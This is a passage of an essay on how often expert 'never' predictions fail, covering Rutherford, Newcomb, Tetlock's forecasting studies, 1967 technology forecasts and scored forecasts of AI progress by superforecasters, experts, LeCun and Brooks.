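The obvious fix is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. Elga replies that this makes the range pointless, since the person acts exactly as if they had a sharp credence of 45%. Another fix is to consider both bets together and plan to take at least one. Elga objects that a person who refused Bet A would then have to accept Bet B, but could refuse Bet B if nobody had offered them Bet A, even though their beliefs and the money at stake would be the same in both cases.

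This last result is less strange than Elga suggests, because people who see two offers coming can accept the first to avoid refusing both. His argument is also about ideal reasoners, and a real forecaster may use a range to show how little evidence supports a number. But he is right to ask for a decision rule. A forecaster who gives a range should be able to say what they would do at each end of it, and will need a single number if someone is going to score the forecast.

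A range of probabilities also has to exclude some values, or evidence cannot narrow it. Without any evidence, "never say never" amounts to the widest range, from just above 0 to just below 100%. Suppose that new evidence multiplies the odds of X by a million. A credence of one in a million becomes about 50%, but the range also contained one in a trillion, which becomes one in a million, and far smaller numbers that are still close to zero. The updated range still runs from just above 0 to just below 100%, so a person who holds it can learn no more from evidence than someone who began at zero.

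## What past "never" predictions show

To estimate the chance of an outcome that an argument says is impossible, a forecaster needs the chance that the argument is unsound and the chance of the outcome if it is. A good historical record would give the estimate directly. If 15% of the things that experts had called impossible later happened, 15% would be a natural starting estimate for the next one. Many people who say "never say never" appeal to such a record informally. They point out that experts said nobody would fly or draw power from the atom, and conclude that experts who say "never" about AI are probably wrong too.

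To judge this induction, a reader has to know what the experts really said, and how many other negative forecasts held up.

### Rutherford and "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking moonshine. Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

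The blog post *Advent calendar 23* (2011) argues that the remark was reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing a new accelerator, built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, that fired protons at atoms. A proton that set off a nuclear reaction could release much more energy than it carried, but very few protons set one off, and the machine used far more energy than it produced. The post compares the idea to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN. Rutherford was right about this method, and no power station uses it.

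Reactors use neutrons instead. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. When it splits a uranium nucleus, it frees more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in the same month as Rutherford's speech, but chemists did not discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938. Rutherford was missing a decisive fact, so his mistake was a "failure of imagination" in Clarke's terms.

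Reporters also made Rutherford's forecast sound stronger than it was. The Calgary Daily Herald's headline was "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible". But in the article, excerpted on the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, he said that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, "but there is no indication of it yet". He was describing the science of 1933 and left the future open. Still, his critics have a point, because he did not limit the word "moonshine" to proton beams.

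Writers disagree about what Rutherford privately expected. *Advent calendar 23* cites a study by the historian of science John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was well aware of the atom's potential. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he feared its energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. According to the University of Auckland's *Happy Birthday, Ernest Rutherford*, he saw little practical use in his work and changed his view of nuclear power only just before he died. On either account, his forecast rested on the lack of a known method, not on a proof or a law of nature.

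### Newcomb and the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed something like a proof in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a 1901 magazine article. He compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force, and that even then the machine would carry only its owner.

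Newcomb repeated the case in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would let people fly long distances, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. By the time the book came out in 1906, Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles, though few people believed it. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence as a prediction that had failed.

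Newcomb's forecast was conditional, since he allowed that a new force or a material a hundred times as strong as steel might make flight possible. But the Wrights used spruce, muslin, wire and a petrol engine. The web page *Historical Perspective* defends him by arguing that the Wrights relied on aerodynamic principles unknown to physics at the time. They did learn a great deal about wings and control from their own experiments, but this was knowledge of how to arrange known materials, and Newcomb had written that "mere ingenious contrivances" would go on failing.

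His scaling law is correct. The trouble is what he inferred from it. A wing's lift depends on its area S and its speed v:

lift ∝ S × v²

A machine of twice the size must lift eight times the weight with four times the area, so it has to fly about 1.4 times as fast, which takes a more powerful engine. Any given engine and material therefore limit how large a flying machine can be. The law alone does not determine that limit, and Newcomb gave no calculation that put it below the weight of a man. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could avoid the problem by changing the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb conceded that his law applied only to machines built on the same model.

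The 1901 article makes several other negative claims, and it is fairer to score them all than just the famous one. Newcomb wrote that nobody can square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube (with ruler and compasses, as the ancient problems require), and mathematicians have proved this. He sided, correctly, with the scientists who had scoffed when Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain with dynamite. He doubted that airships would carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. Zeppelins carried passengers for some years, but airships never became ordinary transport. But he also wrote that no human eye would ever see a molecule, and that the worlds astronomers had detected around other stars would stay invisible for ever. Microscopes that do not use light have since produced images of single molecules, and astronomers have photographed planets orbiting other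 stars. He also thought it hardly conceivable that anybody would fly from Boston to New York faster than the train.

These claims come from one man's article, which is too small a sample for statistics. But the claims based on a proof or a well-understood mechanism held up better than those based on the limits of the instruments and engines of the time.

Newcomb anticipated the "never say never" reply. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He was right about the inference even though he was wrong about the aeroplane. Anyone defending a long-sought wonder can now cite his mistake. *Historical Perspective*, which retells it, appears on a website about the perpetual motion wheel that Johann Bessler claimed to have built in the eighteenth century.

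### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Suppose experts make 1,000 negative predictions and 50 fail. Because readers are more interested in the failures, a writer collects only those 50 in a book. Every "never" in the book turned out wrong, although the true failure rate was 5%.

Real collections may include a few predictions that held, but this hardly helps. Let f be the share of negative predictions that fail, a the chance that a failed one gets into the collection, and b the chance that a prediction that held gets in. The share of failures in the collection is then

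fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

If a collection includes 50% of the predictions that failed and 0.1% of those that held up, then 96% of the predictions in it will be failures when the true failure rate is 5%, and 99.8% when the true rate is 50%. Readers would come away with the same impression in either case.

Some of the collected predictions are not genuine. Charles Duell, who ran the United States Patent Office in 1899, is often quoted as saying that everything that can be invented has been invented, but nobody has found a record of him saying it.

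Failed promises are as easy to collect as failed "never" predictions. *The Perils of Prediction* includes a forecast that schools would surround classrooms with electromagnetic fields to improve pupils' memories. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded the forecasts of well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates exponential progress, an accuracy of 7%. A list of such failures would be no better as evidence that the next promise will fail.

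### "Never" claims that have held

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to the three geometrical problems that Newcomb later discussed. Mathematicians had not yet proved the problems insoluble, and physicists had not yet formulated the conservation of energy. The Academy relied mostly on a long run of failures, which is the weakest ground for saying "never", but its judgment has not been shown wrong in the two and a half centuries since.

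The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein made more varied negative forecasts. In an essay written around 1950 about life in 2000, he listed eight things that people would not get soon, if ever.

| Heinlein's item | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time travel | Has not happened |
| Travel faster than light | Has not happened, and relativity appears to forbid it |
| Sending matter by "radio" | Has not happened; quantum teleportation transfers a particle's state, not the particle |
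| Human-like robots with human-like reactions | Arguable; humanoid robots exist and chatbots converse fluently, but no robot has a person's full range of reactions |
| Creation of life in a laboratory | Depends on the definition; in 2010 Craig Venter's team made a bacterium run on a synthetic genome, but the rest of the cell came from a living one |
| A real understanding of what thought is | Too vague to score |
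| Scientific proof of life after death | Has not happened |
| A permanent end to war | Has not happened |

No prediction on the list has clearly failed, and if "soon" meant "by 2000", the list was very accurate. Heinlein's positive forecasts in the same essay were more mixed. He correctly expected telephones small enough to carry in a handbag, but he also expected the conquest of cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

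However, anyone can build a good record of this kind by predicting that absurd things will never happen. Time travel and faster-than-light travel were fairly safe choices. Human-like robots and artificial life are more interesting cases because no known law of nature forbids them, so the predictions are arguable. A success rate for negative forecasts therefore means little unless someone independent chose the questions and wrote down the answers in advance.

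### How often "impossible" events happened

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study that meets this standard. Over about 20 years he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts. Events that they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and events that they called a sure thing failed to happen about 27% of the time. Leonard Mlodinow gives these figures in his New York Times review of *Superforecasting* by Tetlock and Gardner (2015).

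Experts' confident denials failed 15% of the time in a large set of predictions that nobody had picked for being wrong. That rate is far too high if "impossible" is meant literally. But the questions were about politics and economics, not technology. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and that experts rated how likely each was from 0 to 10. An expert who gave the first outcome a zero was predicting that a recession or weak growth would not come in a particular period, which is not a claim about what could ever happen.

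Exactly one of the three outcomes occurs, so an outcome picked at random would happen a third of the time. The outcomes that experts dismissed happened 15% of the time, less than half as often, so their dismissals were informative, though overconfident.

Popular accounts have been harsher. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) calls the experts "horrific forecasters" in every domain, over both short and long periods. Tetlock objects to the common summary that the average expert did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. He says in *Superforecasting* that this was true of many of his questions but not all. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years.

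### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

Predictions about AI often cover more than five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a smaller set of forecasts covering up to 25 years. Tetlock had questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would break away.

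The researchers then counted how often events given less than a 50% chance happened, and how often events given more than a 50% chance did not. The figures combine all three periods.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" forecasts that failed, specialists | 2% | 9% |
| "Probably not" forecasts that failed, others | 4% | 10% |
| "Probably" forecasts that failed, specialists | 23% | 24% |
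| "Probably" forecasts that failed, others | 45% | 27% |
| How often the change happened | 8% | 15% |

On these questions, predictions that something wouldn't happen were right much more often than predictions that it would, mostly because the events were rare. Someone who knew nothing and always answered "no" would have been wrong only 8% of the time about nuclear weapons and 15% about borders. The forecasters showed skill by doing better than that.

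Nuclear specialists showed foresight. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes were no better than other forecasters and gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better defined than the science of why borders move. This fits the idea that a "never" deserves more trust where people understand the mechanism.

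The study lists serious limitations. The samples were small, and the forecasters worked fast. They gave probabilities in steps of 10%, with instructions to round "virtually impossible" events down to zero, and they gave zeros to 65% of the questions. The error rates in the table combine those zeros with forecasts of 40%, so they do not measure how often "impossible" events occurred. There were more than 2,000 nuclear forecasts, but every missed event concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea.

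When a rare event doesn't happen, its absence is weak evidence of how likely it was. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse with the same information and reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

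### Technology forecasts for the year 2000

For technology, the most useful scored set consists of predictions that something would happen, rather than that it never would. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel assess them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that the panel's eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

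About 45% of the forecasts passed. Those the panel rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list, so they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker, but he thinks this is the most natural reading. He also warns that many of the forecasts were vague and that the judges differed greatly in how many they passed.

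Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and each fall in cost let more people build new uses for them. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviewed the same forecasts and similarly found that change was slower than expected in transport, materials and medicines, and exceeded past trends only in electronics. He adds that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but did not catch on because people did not want them.

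These forecasts can also be used to test negative predictions. If a sceptic in 1967 had predicted that each item on Kahn and Wiener's list would not happen by 2000, about 55% of those predictions would have been correct, a slightly better record than Kahn and Wiener's own. In computers and communication, the field that includes AI, only about 20% would have been correct.

The comparison needs some care because the sceptic's denials cover only the years to 2000, and the panel could mark a failed forecast "Not Yet". The sceptic is also denying things that two well-informed people had chosen as very likely. The list included hibernation and home satellite broadcasts, but not telepathy.

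Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy. Predictions that things would stay the same did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than predictions of change, which counts directly against the belief that negative forecasts are especially unreliable.

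In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from farming to space travel, and found that they were as likely to put an event too early as too late. That finding depends on comparing predicted dates with actual ones, which is impossible for events that haven't happened yet, so it may understate how often forecasters were too optimistic.

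### Is there a base rate for "never"?

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a group of similar cases. The scored records give very different ones.

| Kind of negative forecast | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| "This country probably won't become a nuclear power", up to 25 years | 2% to 4% |
| "This border probably won't change", up to 25 years | 9% to 10% |
| "This political or economic outcome has little or no chance", mostly up to 5 years | About 15% |
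| "This likely-looking technology won't arrive by 2000", all fields | About 45% |
| The same, for computers and communication only | About 80% |

None of these figures is a base rate for "never", since every forecast in the table had an end date. The differences between them depend at least as much on how the questions were chosen as on who answered them. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expected to build a bomb. Of the 21 candidates on their 1988 list, three (14%) became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. If they had asked about all of the world's 200 or so countries, the same three events would have given a rate of about 1.5%.

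The argument from past mistakes is that an expert who calls something impossible is probably wrong, as Clarke's first law also claims. That requires a failure rate above 50%, and only the last row of the table reaches it. When the denials in that row were made, a long trend of rising capability and falling cost was already moving computing towards the outcome, and serious forecasters had called it very likely. Those denials closely resemble a denial that an AI system will do slightly better next year on a test where scores have climbed for a decade, but not a denial that AI will ever be conscious or end war, because nobody has a trend line for either.

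The records show that experts' confident denials fail too often for a bare "impossible" to justify a probability near zero. If a political expert says that something has no chance of happening in the next few years, a reasonable first estimate of its probability is about 15%, and anyone who wants to go much lower should be able to name the law, proof or mechanism that would prevent it. There is no comparable figure for long-range technology, because nobody has collected a fair sample of "never" forecasts and waited long enough to score it.

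## How negative forecasts about AI have fared

Most scored forecasts in the historical record are about borders, bombs or the technology of the 1960s. The record of AI forecasts is shorter but more relevant. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and some can now be scored because their dates have passed. Few of these people said "never". Most gave a low probability that something would happen by a certain year, which is the easiest kind of negative forecast to check.

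### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, describes a four-month contest between 80 superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate results in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. They forecast and debated in four stages and were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasive written reasons.

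The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, all of which happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
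| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability. This alone does not prove that they judged badly, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. But if the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

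Those two figures exaggerate the error because the four results were not independent. Faster progress in language models than people expected could have produced all of them, so it's fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the speed of AI than four separate ones.

The same participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The participants therefore underestimated AI without being pessimistic about new technology in general.

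Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change. The institute explains that many of the questions were about improbable events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The same rule would have done well in the tournament as a whole but badly on the AI questions.

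### Forecasts made since 2025

In 2025 the institute began a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the aim is to put numbers on beliefs that people usually express as conflicting narratives.

Some of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the article that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the previous best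 models three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, though it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

Another of the panel's forecasts was almost reached while the survey was still running. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

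The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. The median expert on the 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It took 88 hours, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

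The survey of researchers appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

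Todd scored his own forecasts too. In 2025 he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance to an AI solving a major open problem by December 2027. He says he expected a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He was also unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell midway between the faster and slower trends.

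Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the advance in mathematics. He predicted it in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Other forecasts for 2025 were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

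These scores support a fairly narrow criticism of AI sceptics. People who said "not for many years" about a test on which AI was already improving were often wrong, sometimes by decades. Similarly, computer forecasts from 1967 were mostly wrong when they said that a likely-looking advance would not happen. People who forecast a year ahead from current scores did much better.

### LeCun's object on the table

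Yann LeCun made one of the best-known "never" claims about language models in a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His example was that everybody knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. LeCun said he believed that no text anywhere explained this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even a far more powerful one that he called "GPT-5000".

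This forecast is a good example of a negative forecast that others can check. It specifies a method (training on text), a reason the method would fail (the text lacks the information), and a question that anyone can put to a machine.

LeCun's forecast failed quickly. The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, ran on a model trained on text, and it could usually answer that the object would move with the table. GPT-4 did so more reliably in 2023 and could explain the role of friction. LeCun probably went wrong in assuming that because no text explains this, text does not contain it. People rarely write down that objects move with tables, but they write a great deal about spilled drinks, trays, carts and passengers on trains. A model can infer the rule by combining such indirect evidence, without having read it.

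LeCun's question became public when he asked it, so later models may have been trained on the interview or on articles mocking it. That makes the question itself a poor test, but the general result still holds, because current models also answer correctly when a sceptic asks about a vase on a trolley or a cat on a moving rug.

A better defence is that giving the right answer in words is not the same as understanding how things move. LeCun still holds the broader view. In a BBC interview reported in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he grants that language models are very good at programming and mathematics but thinks they solve only well-defined problems. He says they will never manage complicated real-world situations, such as teaching a robot to do housework. His example is a pen stood on its tip and then released. A small child knows that it will fall, but nobody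 can know in which direction. He argues that a language model would offer one prediction, which would probably be wrong.

The pen example is as weak as the table example if it is a claim about what chatbots write, because a chatbot can readily say that the pen will fall and that the direction is unpredictable. LeCun's point is stronger if it is about machines that have to act. A robot that catches falling objects needs to anticipate many possible movements in a fraction of a second, and writing fluently about pens doesn't show that a system can do this. LeCun says that no robot yet understands the physical world as well as a rat does.

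He has based his company on this view. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that in November 2026 LeCun repeated his claim that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. This forecast is much harder to test than the one about the table. "Human-level intelligence" has no agreed test, and developers now also train leading models on images and sound, so a success by one of those models would not refute it. A scorer should leave the general claim open but mark the 2022 example wrong, since the example is wrong even if the general claim is true.

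In 2023, Jessica Taylor described a small puzzle that language models failed, which required writing exactly 20 words with certain words repeated twice or three times in a row. She said models might solve that puzzle by 2025, but expected them to still fail some similar task that is easy for humans. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks this forecast false and says that she underestimated progress.

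### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who complained that people treat AGI as magic, has the most detailed public record of forecasts of any AI sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He uses three labels for the predictions.

| Label | Meaning | What would make it wrong |
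|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") a year | It will not happen before that year | It happens sooner |
| BY a year | It will have happened by that year | It has not happened by then |
| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | It will not happen before 2050 | It happens before 2050 |

"Not in my lifetime" sounds like "never", but Brooks gave it a date, so somebody will be able to score it.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had expected a "next big thing" in AI, beyond the deep learning of the time, no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, but admits he had no idea what it would be. He also says he did not foresee how much SpaceX would increase its use of the Falcon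 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026.

In August 2026, Brooks reviewed the table again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and ruled early on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028. For instance, he had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. He found no robot that could reliably do even one of them. He had also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

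That leaves 19 predictions open. Fourteen have dates between 2030 and 2048, including a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog (no earlier than 2048). The other five are "not in my lifetime":

- Flying cars will make up 0.1% of cars in the United States.
- Private cars will travel through tunnels on pallets at more than 100 miles an hour.
- A car will have an accident in which it applies a programmed solution to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom to sacrifice in a crash.
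- A robot will have a real idea of its own existence, or understand that humans exist in the way a six-year-old does.
- Rockets will carry passengers between places on Earth in about an hour.

Only the forecast about a robot with an idea of its own existence is plainly about the limits of machine intelligence. The others depend at least as much on money, law and what people want to buy.

Brooks's score looks better than it should because a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. "NET 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, later, or never. Somebody who wrote "NET 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record today. Brooks knows that some of his correct entries were poor estimates. He now thinks the robots for elderly people are much further away than 2028, and calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet expects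 to mark those dates correct when they pass. He also writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for robots that can find their way around ordinary homes are "in real danger", because nobody has shown such a robot even in a laboratory. Delay can't make a "no earlier than" date wrong, so Brooks evidently meant these dates partly as estimates of when the robots would arrive, and as estimates some of them were too early.

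The "by" dates are a better test of his judgement because they are wrong if the event comes late. He expected commercial flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but that will not happen. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but now doubts that this will happen.

Brooks also decides for himself what counts. Since 2025 he has used a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but, in his view, are not what their makers promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. Its cars have nobody at the wheel, but staff in control centres can give them instructions, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut turned off thousands of traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that Waymo's staff fell behind,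 and stationary cars blocked junctions.

The distinction between fully driverless taxis and those that get remote help is real, but it affects how Brooks's predictions are scored. One of his open predictions is that no driverless taxi service in a major American city will let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Yet he describes today's services as feeling like Uber or Lyft without a driver, and an independent judge might well say that this prediction has failed. To his credit, he relaxed the standard for a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. He agreed to count taxis that get remote help and still expects to be right, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026.

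Brooks published his predictions, has kept their wording unchanged and reports his misses, which is more than most forecasters do. His record is good evidence that robots and new vehicles spread more slowly than their makers announced in 2018. It's weaker evidence about how accurate he was, because he chose the questions, gave no probabilities and judged the results himself.

### Surveys that offered "never"

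Researchers have sometimes asked AI specialists whether machines will ever reach human-level intelligence. In 2006, Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave the field its name. Respondents to a poll there were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 
Of these, 41% answered "never" and another 41% answered "more than 50 years".

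Ten years later Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said never, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, and none said sooner.

Both polls are now mainly of historical interest. They asked about different things, so the drop from 41% to 25% does not show that fewer specialists believed in a permanent limit. The "never" answers also don't show how confident respondents were, because someone certain that no machine will ever think has to tick the same box as someone who leans slightly that way.

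The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel deals with this by splitting the question in two. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

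Multiplying the answers gives a rough forecast that leaves room for failure. (It is rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

| Most panel members agree that AGI exists | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% |
| By 2050 | 40% |
| By 2065 | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 80% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% |

The date of 2050 is therefore easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI comes before 2100. The experts as a group put the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived between 2050 and 2065.

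The last row is the closest the survey comes to "never", but it also covers AGI arriving in 2150 and a century in which such systems exist but most of the panel refuses to call them AGI. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Neither group treats AGI as certain or rules it out.

### Do the failures cluster?

The negative forecasts that failed in these records are mostly about mathematics, programming and examinations, while those that held are mostly about robots, vehicles and machinery. According to the Korea Times article, this is because AI has advanced fastest where developers have plenty of training data, fast feedback and answers that are clearly right or wrong. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code thousands of times an hour, but a trial of a cancer drug takes years. The article compares this with the Manhattan Project, which needed cleverness but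 consisted mostly of building things. The scientists at Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the cost, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied. He argues that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks that a machine can mark. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates predictions about how fast AI would improve from predictions about its economic effects, which people often conflate. He thinks that those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right,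 and he mentions a long record of failed "AI will never do X" claims. But he asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, and most forecasters expected this.

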